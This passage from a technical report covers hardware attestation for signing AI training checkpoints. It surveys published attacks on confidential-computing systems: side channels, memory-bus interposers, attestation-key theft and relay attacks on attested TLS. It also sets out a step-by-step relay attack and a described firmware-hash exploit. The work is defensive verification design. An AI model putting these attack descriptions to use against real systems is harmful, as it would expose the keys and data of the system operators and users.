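Signature code is an obvious target for side channels because it uses the private key each time it runs. *CounterSEVeillance* used the processor's performance counters to follow an SEV-SNP VM one instruction at a time on fully patched systems. The attack revealed which branches the VM's code took and some properties of the numbers it handled.

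The usual defence is constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on the secret. Such code can still leak information about the data, because SEV-SNP encrypts memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an observer can see when a value recurs there. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) showed that a hypervisor could exploit this encryption to learn a VM's secrets.

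AMD's newer chips can hide the ciphertext from the host's software, but not from someone with a probe on the memory modules. Chuang and colleagues used such a probe to recover ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor with this feature. This result is the most directly relevant to a checkpoint signer that uses ECDSA, because the attack takes the signing key without touching the attestation system.

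AMD also describes PowerHooK, an attack that recovered bytes of an AES encryption key through the processor's power readings. AMD replied that the researchers had found another way to exploit known vulnerabilities, and that SEV-SNP has a setting that addresses the technique. In *SNPeek*, AMD responds similarly to a toolkit for measuring side channels on production machines. Both responses leave mitigation to the customer. Under AMD's firmware specification, a VM's launch policy can require ciphertext hiding, disable the power readings and stop the host from moving the VM's encrypted pages. The attestation report includes this policy, so a verifier can insist on all three protections where the hardware supports them.

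A policy doesn't cover flaws that nobody knew about when AMD wrote the specification. *SKYFALL*, disclosed with Mior, let privileged software on the host sample data that a VM had left in the processor's cache. AMD issued microcode dated 12 August 2026.

Signing only once an hour gives an attacker few chances to observe the key in use, which helps against attacks that average many noisy measurements. It doesn't help against the strongest attacks, such as the one Chuang and colleagues used to recover an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

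### Physical access to the memory

Four published attacks put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module:

| Attack | Memory and protection affected | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 with Intel SGX | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, including SGX attestation keys |
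| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 with Intel SGX, Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | The key that certifies Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD VM |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 with Intel Scalable SGX, Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Control over whether the processor reads old data as current |

The equipment is cheap. KU Leuven puts the price of the Battering RAM module at under 50 euros, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) puts DDRop's at under $200, and Chuang and colleagues built the TEE.fail equipment for under $1,000. Intel confirms that TEE.fail also affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, but treats such attacks as out of scope. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). That position is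 reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre, but much less reassuring when the developer under scrutiny owns the servers and can open them in private.

### What limits the damage

No single defence covers all these routes, so a developer should combine several. Replacing the key every day limits what a thief can do with one stolen copy, but if the leak stays open, the thief can steal each new key too. Constant-time code and a self-check on every signature add almost no overhead and prevent the easier attacks.

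Requiring a minimum firmware version is the verifier's best defence against published software flaws, as long as the chip's root seed is safe. The verifier has to raise the minimum as new flaws appear, and then decide what to do about older runs. The report from a run that finished in October 2025 on firmware with the Fabricked flaw was acceptable then but would fail today. A public log entry from that October shows that nobody backdated the statements after the flaw was disclosed in April, but it doesn't rule out that the developer had already found the flaw independently.

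**Independent signers.** A second signer helps only if one failure is unlikely to expose both keys. Suppose each signer has a 2% chance of leaking its key during the run. If the leaks are independent, the chance that both keys leak is 0.04%, but if both signers run on the same processor model with the same flaw, the chance may be close to 2%. A second signer on another of the example job's 16 machines would therefore add little protection. A better one would run on another maker's processor, in a building that the developer doesn't control. Fabricked and Mior target AMD's chips, so they wouldn't work on an Intel machine, and a physical attacker would need access to both sites.

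The second signer would have to receive the checkpoint and compute the root itself, since otherwise it would only sign the root that the first signer sent. Receiving 700 GB an hour takes a steady connection of about 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief with one key could then no longer sign a model that the second signer had never seen.

A stolen vendor attestation key is normally tied to one chip, because the vendor's certificate links the key to that chip's identifier. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that whoever manages the machines should sign a certificate for each chip's identifier. The verifier then compares the identifier in the attestation evidence with the one in that certificate. If an attacker extracts a key from a machine at home and forges a report with it, the report is tied to a chip that has no such certificate, so the verifier can reject it. The extra check took about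 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype.

The certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issues it, and Sakurai's design assumes that attackers can't reach that organisation's own machines. If the developer issues the certificate, it adds nothing, but a certificate from a cloud provider that rents machines to the developer would be useful. Even without certificates, a verifier can require 16 different chip identifiers for the example job, so that a forger with the key from one broken chip can't invent all 16 machines.

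A key that many machines share, such as AMD's VLEK, lacks this advantage, because a thief who obtained it might be able to pass off their own machine as any of the cloud provider's.

### Revocation

Revocation means telling verifiers to stop accepting something they would otherwise accept. Here it can apply to a checkpoint signing key, a launch measurement or a chip.

To revoke a checkpoint signing key, someone has to publish a signed notice that verifiers will find and believe. During the run, the other VMs can retire the key in a new membership record, but those VMs no longer exist after the run. To prepare for a later leak, the signer can sign a revocation notice for its own key at boot and give it to an outside auditor, who publishes it if the key leaks. If a thief uses the stolen key to publish a notice first, verifiers only stop trusting a key that they shouldn't trust anyway.

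The revocation notice also needs a cut-off, such as the last log entry that verifiers should still accept. Without it, revocation would discard a month of good statements along with the forged ones. A developer who wants to disown statement 412 could abuse the cut-off by claiming that the key leaked at hour 411. The auditor should ask for evidence of the leak, and verifiers should be suspicious of a date that lets the developer disown such a statement.

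If the fault is in the signer's code, verifiers should remove its launch measurement from their list of approved values, because revoking one key would leave all the others from the same faulty code in use. Removing the measurement affects every run that used the image.

Revoking a chip is the slowest remedy. Sakurai notes that someone must first report the compromise to the vendor, which may then take time to act, so the organisation that manages the machine can revoke its own certificate sooner. A developer who extracted the key from their own machine won't report it. Chuang and colleagues' Intel machine had the status "UpToDate" when they extracted its key, so a verifier who checked the vendor's records would have found nothing wrong.

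### Whether the attested VM still holds the key

A signature check shows only whether a signature matches a message and a public key. A thief who has the private key can produce valid signatures, so the check can't reveal whether the signer is the attested VM. Asking the signer to sign a random challenge doesn't help, because the thief can sign that too.

If attestation reports are trustworthy, a new one containing the key's hash shows that the approved software is still running and still uses the key. But the report would be the same if a thief also had a copy of the key.

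Outsiders can detect a theft only when the thief's statements conflict with the signer's. If the run stopped at hour 412 without a closing statement, the thief can continue the chain with statement 413, and no one can tell from the signatures that a different machine signed it.

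## Checking the chain as a verifier

A developer who wants outsiders to trust a model from the example job must give them the weights, the signed statements, the membership records, every machine's key record and CPU report, the reports from the GPUs and switches, and the certificates. Because the developer is the party under suspicion, outsiders must get the values they compare this evidence with from another source.

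The verifier checks the chain from the chip maker down to the weights, because it can't trust a field in a report until it has checked the report's signature. The byte positions are those in AMD's report. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) lists them in an expired draft of a format for sharing expected values.

| Check | What the verifier reads | What it should find | What skipping it allows |
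|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificates | The chip's certificate, the two above it and AMD's revocation list | A chain to the verifier's own copy of AMD's root, with nothing revoked | An attacker invents a chip maker and signs reports on a laptop |
| 2. Report signature | Bytes 0–671, and the signature from byte 672 | A valid signature under the chip's key | An attacker edits any field |
| 3. TCB version | Reported version (384–391) and launch version (496–503) | Both at or above the verifier's minimum | Flawed firmware leaks the signing key or forges reports |
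| 4. Debugging and migration | Policy (8–15) | Both forbidden | The host reads the VM's memory or copies the VM |
| 5. Launch measurement | Bytes 144–191 | A value reproduced from source | Any program passes |
| 6. VMPL | Bytes 48–51 | 0 | Whoever controls the kernel attests their own key |
| 7. Report data | Bytes 80–143 | The hash of the key's record, with the right label and run identifier | A genuine report for another key passes |
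| 8. GPU evidence | Every GPU and switch report | Approved firmware, confidential mode, a nonce derived from the signing key, and a digest in the key's record | Training runs on GPUs that the host can tamper with |
| 9. Membership | The membership records | Evidence that passes checks 1 to 8 for every machine ever listed | An unattested machine supplies part of the weights |
| 10. Statement signature | The statement's exact bytes | A valid signature under the attested key | The developer edits the step or the root |
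| 11. Linked statements | Sequence numbers and previous digests | An unbroken chain from statement 0 to the closing statement | The developer drops or replaces a checkpoint |
| 12. Checkpoint root | The files themselves | The root in the signed statement | The developer ships other weights |
| 13. Configuration | Digests of the settings, container image and data manifest | The digests of what the developer promised | Approved code trains with other settings or data |

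Once the verifier has the expected values, a computer that takes a millisecond per signature finishes the first 11 checks in a few seconds. Hashing the weights takes longer, but the verifier can reject most bad bundles before reading the weights.

Verification libraries often split this work between two functions. One checks the certificates and the signature, and the other compares the remaining fields with values the caller sets. The second function may skip any field the caller leaves unset, so a program that doesn't specify a VMPL can get a positive result for a report from any level.

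### Details that are easy to get wrong

**Certificates.** AMD's key server needs the chip identifier and the TCB version to find the right certificate, so the verifier has to read both, still unverified, from the report before it can check the signature. The certificate contains the same two values, and the verifier should require them to match the report's. As Asad and colleagues advise, the verifier needs its own copy of AMD's root certificate, as it does of NVIDIA's. According to Contrast's documentation, its command-line program has AMD's root and intermediate certificates built in.

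An attestation report contains four TCB versions: the running version, the reported version (from which the chip derived its signing key), the committed version and the launch version. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the host can set the reported version, so a legitimate machine with new firmware may fail a check on that version until its operator raises it. Each TCB version field holds four component versions on older processors and five on newer ones, so a parser written for the older layout would misread the newer one.

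Version numbers don't show whether a fix is switched on, so version 5 of the report lists which mitigations were active at launch and which are active now. Another field, at bytes 64–71, shows whether the machine has checked for memory aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same memory. *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, from AMD, directs verifiers to that field to confirm AMD's fix.

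At a minimum, the VM's policy should forbid debugging and migration. The migration setting matters partly because of a firmware flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2021-26349* (2022), that could lead an imported VM to trust a dishonest migration agent. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit of the confidential VMs in which Meta processes WhatsApp messages, recommends five further settings: ciphertext hiding, 256-bit memory encryption, a single processor socket, no power readings and no memory attached through CXL (a type of expansion link). Meta replied that its kernel didn't support them yet. Contrast forbids CXL but leaves the other four optional, so a verifier who insists on all five will probably reject some honest developers.

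A verifier who requires 16 different chip identifiers should accept only reports signed with a VCEK, because certificates for the shared VLEK don't contain a chip identifier.

On Intel machines, the verifier follows Intel's certificate chain and compares MRTD and the runtime registers instead of a single measurement. A TDX quote has no VMPL field, so a review of the measured code replaces check 6.

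### Where the expected values come from

The launch measurement is 48 bytes that reveal nothing about the program behind them. The best way to get an expected value is to reproduce it:

1. Obtain the source code of the virtual firmware, kernel and initial ramdisk, which contains the signer.
2. Build each component, with the same compiler and library versions as the developer.
3. Give the results to a tool such as sev-snp-measure, along with the kernel's command line and the number of virtual CPUs. The CPU count matters because the firmware also measures the CPUs' starting state.
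4. Compare the output with bytes 144–191 of every CPU report.
5. Read the source, or rely on someone who has.

Suppose the developer skips all this and puts a file called expected-measurement.txt in the bundle, and every report matches it. The developer could have copied the value out of the reports, so the verifier learns only that all the VMs started with the same code. That code might generate a key and then email the private half to the developer.

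A verifier needs a reproducible build as well as the published source. Trail of Bits described how a Meta engineer could have exploited the lack of one in the WhatsApp system, where someone compiled the virtual firmware by hand. The engineer changes the firmware so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's hash instead of all 32. Ordinary tests still pass, and Meta approves and publishes the new measurement. The engineer then searches for a malicious ramdisk whose hash starts with the right 4 bytes, which takes about 4 billion attempts, and boots it under the approved measurement. Meta responded with automated builds that record where each binary came from, and said it was working towards reproducibility. NCC Group (2025), which reviewed the same system, concluded that full verifiability would require all files and binaries to be open source and covered by attestation.

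Few frontier developers are likely to publish their training code. An auditor could instead rebuild the image under a confidentiality agreement and sign the resulting measurement. Other verifiers would then trust the auditor. Glaze's draft defines a common format for such signed reference values on AMD machines.

Some services fetch the expected values themselves. In a review for Google, NCC Group (2025) describes Intel's attestation service checking TDX quotes against reference manifests and policy data from Google Cloud's infrastructure. A customer who uses the service that way still depends on Google to define a good machine. Relying on the developer's cloud provider for this may be acceptable, but relying on the developer is not.

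A verifier can accept specific measurements or any image that a particular key has signed. *TrustMee* (2026), which discusses the same choice for pieces of verification software, explains that pinning a hash prevents a return to an older version. A verifier that trusts a signer instead lets that signer choose the version, and must therefore enforce expiry and revocation. Pinned values also need maintenance. After researchers found flaws in the disk encryption that several confidential VM projects use, Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) told verifiers to stop accepting unpatched versions.

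For the other expected values, the verifier can take minimum firmware versions from AMD's security bulletins, reference measurements for the GPUs from NVIDIA, and the purpose label from the specification of the record format. The promised configuration should come from a document that the developer published or gave to a regulator before the run, because a developer who writes the promise afterwards can make it fit whatever the job did.

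### During the run and afterwards

While the job runs, the verifier can choose the nonce by sending 32 random bytes to each of the 16 VMs. Each signer then requests a new report for a record that contains the nonce, its own public key and the digest of the latest statement. These reports give the same information as the daily ones, but the verifier can pick the time at random, so the developer can't prepare for it. This works only if the signers can still reach the report interface.

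A verifier working from an archive can't query the VMs, because they are gone, so it has to date the reports from log entries, timestamps or nonces that an auditor published at the time. It also needs things that are easy to forget to save, such as the revocation lists from the month of the run and the exact compiler for rebuilding the image. Expired certificates and later firmware changes don't invalidate an old report if independent evidence shows that the report was made while the certificate was valid.

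### Four bundles from the example job

Assume that the example job made 720 checkpoints, one every 360 steps, and that machine 7 failed after statement 412. Machine 17 replaced it. The bundle should therefore contain 17 CPU reports and, with eight GPUs and four switches per machine, 204 device reports. The verifier has rebuilt the image and expects the signer to run at VMPL0.

| | Valid | Key made for another purpose | Privilege too low | Report missing |
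|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU reports | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 16 of 17 |
| Certificates, signature, TCB version, policy and measurement | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass for the 16 |
| VMPL in the signer's report | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Label in the record that matches the report data | checkpoint-key | log-client-key | checkpoint-key | checkpoint-key |
| Verdict on the final model | Accept | Reject | Reject | Not established |

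In the valid bundle, all 17 reports pass. All 16 original machines signed the first membership record, and at least nine of the 15 survivors signed the one that added machine 17. The statements link without a gap, and the last checkpoint is at step 259,200, as the developer promised. The verifier hashes the release files into the weights root w, combines it with the published values o and s, and gets the root in statement 720. The digests of the settings, image and data manifest match the promised ones.

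In this bundle, the statements are signed with a key made for another purpose. The service module at VMPL0 also created an Ed25519 key for its connection to the public log, and a thief stole that key and used it to sign statements about a different model. The report is genuine, its VMPL is 0 and its measurement is right.

If the thief supplies the true record, its hash matches the report data but its label is "log-client-key". If the thief changes the label to "checkpoint-key", the hash no longer matches. The thief would also have to forge the membership record, because it lists a different key for machine 1.

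An attacker who controls the Linux kernel on machine 1 could create a key, write a perfect record for it and request a report. Every field would match except bytes 48–51, which would be 02 00 00 00 instead of the expected 00 00 00 00 because the request came from too low a privilege level. The verifier should reject the bundle and investigate what happened on machine 1, since an attacker in the kernel could also have tampered with the training.

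A developer might supply the 16 reports from the start of the run but forget or withhold the one for machine 17, which joined later. A verifier can detect this because the second membership record lists the digest of machine 17's CPU report, and no file in the bundle has that digest. Counting the reports might not reveal the gap, because the job has 16 machines and the bundle has 16 reports.

The first 412 checkpoints are unaffected. From statement 413 onwards, machine 17, whose evidence file is missing, held a sixteenth of the model and took part in every update, so the verifier should withhold approval of the final weights and ask for the file. The developer can safely supply it late because the membership record already fixes its digest. If the file no longer exists, the verifier can still rely on the fact that at least nine attested machines checked machine 17 before admitting it. Some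 verifiers might accept that, as they would accept a lead machine's checks of the others.

### Verifiers that left out a check

The WhatsApp audit is the best public record of such mistakes, because the WhatsApp app is itself a verifier. Before sending messages, the app checks an SEV-SNP report whose report data contains the hash of the server's public key, the same binding as for a checkpoint signing key. Trail of Bits found 28 issues and rated eight of them high. All eight concerned what the attestation covered or how software checked it. Five were missing checks:

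| Missing check | What an attacker could do | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| A nonce from the client | Copy a VM's key once and impersonate that VM from then on | Included a random value from each connection in the report |
| The TCB version in AMD's certificate | Run compromised old firmware that claims the latest version | Compared the versions with the certificate and set a minimum |
| The chip's identity | Use an attestation key extracted from somebody else's chip | Published the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log |
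| The namespace of the log entry | Use a measurement from an unmonitored test log, or a VM built for another task | Fixed it |
| The GPU's evidence | Insert a device that poses as an NVIDIA GPU and records the data | Fixed it |

In both the namespace mistake and the bundle with a key made for another purpose, the verifier accepts a genuine credential in the wrong role. The missing chip check shows the limits of revocation. Trail of Bits reported that keys from compromised AMD chips were freely available online and that AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips.

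Two of the other high-rated findings involved inputs that the launch measurement didn't cover. The host supplied a file of environment variables, one of which could make the VM load a malicious library at startup. The host also supplied tables describing the VM's hardware, and these tables could contain code that writes to the VM's memory. In both cases the attestation report would have passed every check in the verifier's list, and only a review of the measured code could have found the problem. Meta now restricts the variables and uses a bootloader that verifies the tables. The remaining high-rated finding was the build that nobody could reproduce.

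According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta resolved 16 issues before launch, partly addressed four and left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits also says that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. This slightly overstates the fixes, because the audit lists two high-severity issues, the chip check and the reproducible build, as only partially resolved.

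A less serious finding was that the system computed the digest of a directory of model weights without the file names, so an insider could have renamed files without changing the digest. Meta left this unresolved, arguing that these files can't introduce unmeasured code. But a checkpoint verifier cares which weights the program loads, even if no code changes.

*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) also describes a freshness failure, in an open-source reference implementation of an attestation verifier. Veraison's scheme for one kind of TPM quote checked the signature and the register values but never compared the quote's nonce with the one the verifier had issued. The result still included a nonce, which hid the omission. Sokolov replayed an old quote into a new session, and the verifier approved it. After a one-line change to the scheme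 and a new policy rule, the verifier rejected the same quote. He concluded from the source code that Veraison's other TPM scheme had the same gap and that its SEV-SNP scheme did not. He used a software TPM, which matters little because the fault was in the verifier. A checkpoint verifier would face this problem on Azure, where the evidence includes a vTPM quote.

Other verifiers checked the wrong thing or misread their input:

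- Constellation, Edgeless Systems' software for confidential Kubernetes clusters, failed to bind the TPM's register state into its attestation up to version 2.5.1, according to Miggo's *GHSA-r2h5-3hgw-8j34*. Version 2.5.2 fixed it.
- A Contrast coordinator, the component that attests the other containers, didn't verify the secret seed it received when recovering from a restart. GitLab's *GHSA-vqv5-385r-2hf8* (2025) explains that an attacker could set up a coordinator with a manifest that passed validation and a seed the attacker knew. For a checkpoint verifier, the equivalent is approving the code without establishing who holds the key.
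- Google's go-attestation library misread a list of trusted hashes in a TPM event log because it didn't skip some vendor-specific bytes, as GitLab's *GHSA-9r4w-jg96-92mv* (2026) describes. According to Corgea's *GHSA-9r4w-jg96-92mv*, a crafted log could add hashes of the attacker's choice to the verifier's trusted list, so that it accepted a compromised boot. The advisory points to release 0.6.0.

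A check can also run without having any effect. In the WhatsApp system, a service verified the model files against the public log at startup, but the main program started even if the check failed. SUSE (2026) distributes a tool for SEV-SNP reports whose changelog lists a VMPL check on Microsoft's Hyper-V being downgraded from an error to a warning. That may suit machines where Microsoft's paravisor makes the request, but a script that looks only for errors would accept the low-privilege bundle.

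Trail of Bits thinks that negative tests, which check that a system rejects bad input, would have caught many of the problems at Meta. Tests for a checkpoint verifier can start from one valid bundle and introduce a single fault each. Most of the faulty reports are easy to get. Anyone who rents an SEV-SNP machine that allows custom launches can start a VM with debugging on, a modified image or a wrong label, and AMD's hardware will sign a genuine report for it. Outdated firmware and revoked certificates are harder to arrange, and those tests will probably need a made-up root certificate that the production verifier must never trust.

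## The same binding in RA-TLS, AWS Nitro Enclaves and Apple Private Cloud Compute

Engineers tied keys to attested software well before anyone applied the idea to checkpoints, mostly to protect connections to servers. In those systems, a client checks that only approved code will receive its data before sending it. Because the server is running at the time, the client can choose a nonce and can withhold the data if a check fails. These options aren't available to someone who verifies a checkpoint three years after the run.

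### RA-TLS

TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, normally relies on a certificate authority to vouch that a public key belongs to a domain name. Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, replaced the certificate authority with Intel's hardware. Their design, RA-TLS, works like this:

1. At each start, the server's enclave generates a TLS key pair, which it never writes to disk.
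2. The enclave puts the hash of the public key in its report data, and Intel's quoting enclave signs the report.
3. The enclave writes a certificate for the key, signs it itself, and adds the quote and its supporting evidence as extra fields.
4. A client receives the certificate in the ordinary TLS handshake. It checks the quote, compares the hash in the report data with the certificate's key, and compares the enclave's measurement with the value it expects.

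RA-TLS requires no change to TLS, because the common libraries let an application add its own certificate checks. Knauth and colleagues built versions of RA-TLS for OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS.

The first two steps are the same as a checkpoint signer's, and the certificate is a good model for an archive. The version that doesn't depend on Intel's online service contains the quote, the firmware status, the machine's certificate chain and the revocation lists. It takes up at least 11,000 bytes, ten times the size of a typical web certificate, which is a burden for a server that opens many connections. The 16 VMs of the example job would need only 176 KB in total, and the archive would include the revocation lists from the month of the run.

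RA-TLS's way of ensuring freshness is harder to copy. The enclave requests its quote when it creates the key, so the quote can't contain a client's nonce. Knauth and colleagues instead rely on the timestamps in the evidence and suggest replacing keys and certificates often. They also warn that a verifier inside an enclave has no trusted clock, so it can't tell whether a revocation list is out of date. A lead machine that checks the other 15 VMs has the same problem, since its clock comes from the host.

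### Diverted connections

An RA-TLS client learns which software it has reached but not whose server it is. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses RA-TLS and a similar IETF proposal, and finds that an attacker could redirect a connection to any server that runs the same software in protected hardware. This is harmless while all such machines are secure, but an attacker who has compromised one of them, wherever it is, can redirect clients to it and read what they send.

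Sakurai, who is concerned with physical attacks, argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine an attacker can physically reach. A certificate from the organisation that manages the machine would then prevent such diversion.

*Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping both the ordinary certificate and the attestation, so that either can fail without weakening the other. Checkpoint signing can use the same idea. If the developer also signs each statement with its usual company key, a thief who copies the attested key still can't issue statements in the developer's name. The extra signature doesn't stop a dishonest developer from signing a false statement, but it makes the statement harder to disown.

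### Relayed evidence

A relay attack passes on evidence from the genuine server. Suppose the report data is a hash of the client's nonce n and the server's public TLS key K, as in Contrast, and an attacker has copied the private half of K:

1. The attacker redirects the client's connection to its own machine, and the client sends n.
2. The attacker connects to the genuine VM and sends n as its own nonce. The VM returns a genuine report that covers n and K.
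3. The attacker completes the client's handshake with its own temporary encryption key, signs the handshake with the stolen key, and passes on the report.
4. The client finds an approved measurement, a fresh nonce and the right public key, so it sends its data. The attacker reads the data and forwards it to the VM, so that the replies look normal.

The attack works because the report covers n and K but nothing specific to the connection between the client and the attacker.

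In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven choices of report data with ProVerif, which, like Tamarin, searches for attacks on protocols. All seven allowed relays, including the client's nonce, the server's public key and combinations of the two. Meta's updated design for WhatsApp uses one of those combinations. The random value that Meta added after Trail of Bits' audit stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but a thief with the key can send that value to the VM and get a new report containing it.

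Sakurai considers designs robust against relays if they bind the server's certificate. This binding works while the private key stays in the VM. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues differ from Sakurai mainly in assuming that the key can leak. One possible cause they give is poor randomness, and they mention AMD's RDSEED fault.

### Attesting after the handshake

To defend against relay attacks, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. The report can then cover a value derived from secrets unique to that TLS connection. In a relay, the client's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to the VM have different secrets, so the VM's report doesn't match what the client expects. Evidence sent with the server's certificate can't cover the keys that encrypt application data, because TLS 1.3 derives those keys only later in the handshake.

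Several projects have accepted the finding. The confidential computing project Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026 for the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. One IETF draft was withdrawn in July, and Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, replied in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw is in a protocol construction and not in the hardware or in remote attestation itself. Anjuna has a commercial interest in that reading, but the reading is correct, since the remedy uses the same hardware reports.

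Researchers still disagree about attestation during the handshake. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes it, and four of its five authors had written *Separate but Together* with Sardar a year earlier. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues object that the draft's report data contains no shared secret. They also think the later attestation that the draft adds makes the early one pointless.

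Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, avoid relays without putting a shared secret in the report. Their system, TLSLatch, binds the server's key share Y, the public value that the server generates afresh for each connection:

b = H(role, group, Y)

The role is the side that sent Y, and the group is the mathematical group Y belongs to. The client computes b from its own handshake and doesn't send its data until it has verified a report containing the same value. A program inside the VM requests a report for Y only if it has seen a local connection send Y, so an attacker can't get a report for its own key share. If that program works as intended, a shared secret isn't strictly necessary. The proof covers theft of the server's long-term certificate key, but not theft of the temporary private value used to compute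 Y.

### Relays and checkpoint signing

An attacker gains nothing by relaying a checkpoint signature, because the verifier sends no secret data and the attacker can't change the signed statement. The main danger is a leaked key, and binding evidence to a connection doesn't help against that.

Relay attacks do matter inside the training job, where the VMs exchange gradients over live connections. An attacker who copied one machine's channel key could read and replace that machine's gradients while the machine still passed attestation. The job should therefore attest each channel after its handshake, and again whenever a machine reconnects. The same applies to a VM that fetches a key from a broker.

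Two other advisories in the list compiled by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues apply directly to checkpoint verifiers:

- Cocos AI's software could accept AMD evidence whose report data was empty or missing, which removes the link between the hardware and the key altogether.
- Edgeless Systems reported that the policies Contrast generates didn't detect every substituted container image. A job that relies on such a policy to fix its training program could run a different one.

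Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues compare the relay flaw's score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9 and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are a poor basis for that ranking. A relay needs a stolen key, whereas Fabricked lets a host forge the reports that every binding depends on, including bindings made after the handshake.

### The attestation document of a Nitro Enclave

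A Nitro Enclave is a small, isolated VM that an Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer splits off from a rented server, called the parent instance. It has no disk or network connection of its own and communicates only with its parent. The Nitro hypervisor, AWS's virtualisation layer, produces the enclave's evidence, and the trust chain leads to AWS instead of a processor maker.

The hypervisor issues a signed attestation document. AWS lists its main fields:

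| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Module ID and timestamp | The module that issued the document, and the time in milliseconds |
| Platform configuration registers (PCRs) | SHA-384 measurements of the enclave |
| Certificate and CA bundle | The certificate for the key that signed the document, and the chain above it |
| Public key (optional) | A key with which the recipient can encrypt data to the enclave |
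| User data (optional) | Any further data that the enclave wants signed |
| Nonce (optional) | A value that the recipient chose |

AWS defines six measurements for an enclave. PCR0 covers the whole image, PCR1 the kernel and boot files, and PCR2 the application. PCR3 identifies the parent instance's access role, PCR4 the instance itself, and PCR8 the certificate that signed the image. On AMD machines, one launch measurement covers the code, and a verifier has to learn who is running it from another source.

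AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) uses the document to release secrets:

1. The enclave creates a key pair and requests a document with the public half in the public key field.
2. It sends KMS the document and some encrypted data, by way of the parent instance.
3. KMS checks the document's signature and compares the PCRs with the policy attached to the decryption key. It refuses the request if they don't match, as Anjuna's *AWS Nitro Cryptographic Attestation* describes.
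4. KMS decrypts the data, encrypts the result with the enclave's public key and returns it. The parent instance passes on the reply but can't read it.

This exchange doesn't need a nonce. If the parent replays an old document, KMS encrypts its reply with a public key whose private key only the original enclave had. A verifier of signatures doesn't get this protection automatically, because it sends nothing back that only the enclave could decrypt.

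KMS enforces its policies itself, but any other service, including a checkpoint verifier, must write its own rules for accepting an attestation document. The verifier should also be careful with the user data field. Anjuna suggests using this field to show where data came from, reasoning that the enclave must have processed whatever appears there. As with report data, that fails if the enclave copies in whatever a caller sends.

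### What AWS offers for GPU instances

Nitro Enclaves can't use GPUs, so they could hold a checkpoint signing key but couldn't run the training. For whole instances, AWS provides the NitroTPM, a virtual TPM that can issue an attestation document signed by the Nitro hypervisor. Suzaki suspected that AMD's attestation doesn't cover AWS's virtual TPM, but the NitroTPM document doesn't depend on AMD because AWS vouches for it directly.

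The document has the same three optional fields, each holding up to 1,024 bytes according to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*. AMD and Intel allow only 64 bytes. The 118-byte key record in the earlier worked example would fit whole into the user data field, so the developer couldn't be left with only its hash. Even the smallest ML-DSA public key would be too long for any of these fields. AWS intends the public key field for encryption keys, so the signer should not use it.

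AMD's reports contain no date, but AWS also signs the time it created the document. The hypervisor supplies that time, so a developer who rents the machine can't choose it.

According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, PCR0 and PCR1, which normally cover the earliest boot code, always contain constant values on the NitroTPM so that AWS can update that code safely. A verifier therefore can't detect a change in AWS's firmware. PCR4 covers the boot manager, and the usual chain of checks has to extend from there to the training program.

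The attestation document has no field for a GPU's own report, so the signer would have to collect that report separately, if the instance's GPUs can produce one, and put its digest in the user data. AWS provides a command that requests a document with any public key, user data and nonce, so the signer must also prevent the training code from running that command.

A Nitro Enclave could hold the checkpoint signing key and check the NitroTPM attestation documents of the training instances before signing anything. This is the separate signing VM described earlier, with AWS attesting both the enclave and the training instances. The arrangement would suit a developer who rents from AWS, because the developer can't open the machines and AWS has little reason to help it cheat. It would be much less convincing for a model that Amazon trained itself.

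### Apple Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers need the unencrypted request to run the model, which rules out end-to-end encryption. The client must therefore decide which servers may decrypt its request.

Each server, or node, runs on Apple chips and contains a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. According to Apple's security guide, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, the Secure Enclave generates and protects the node's keys, verifies the software during boot, and attests to the node's software and configuration. One of those keys decrypts requests, and the node replaces it periodically.

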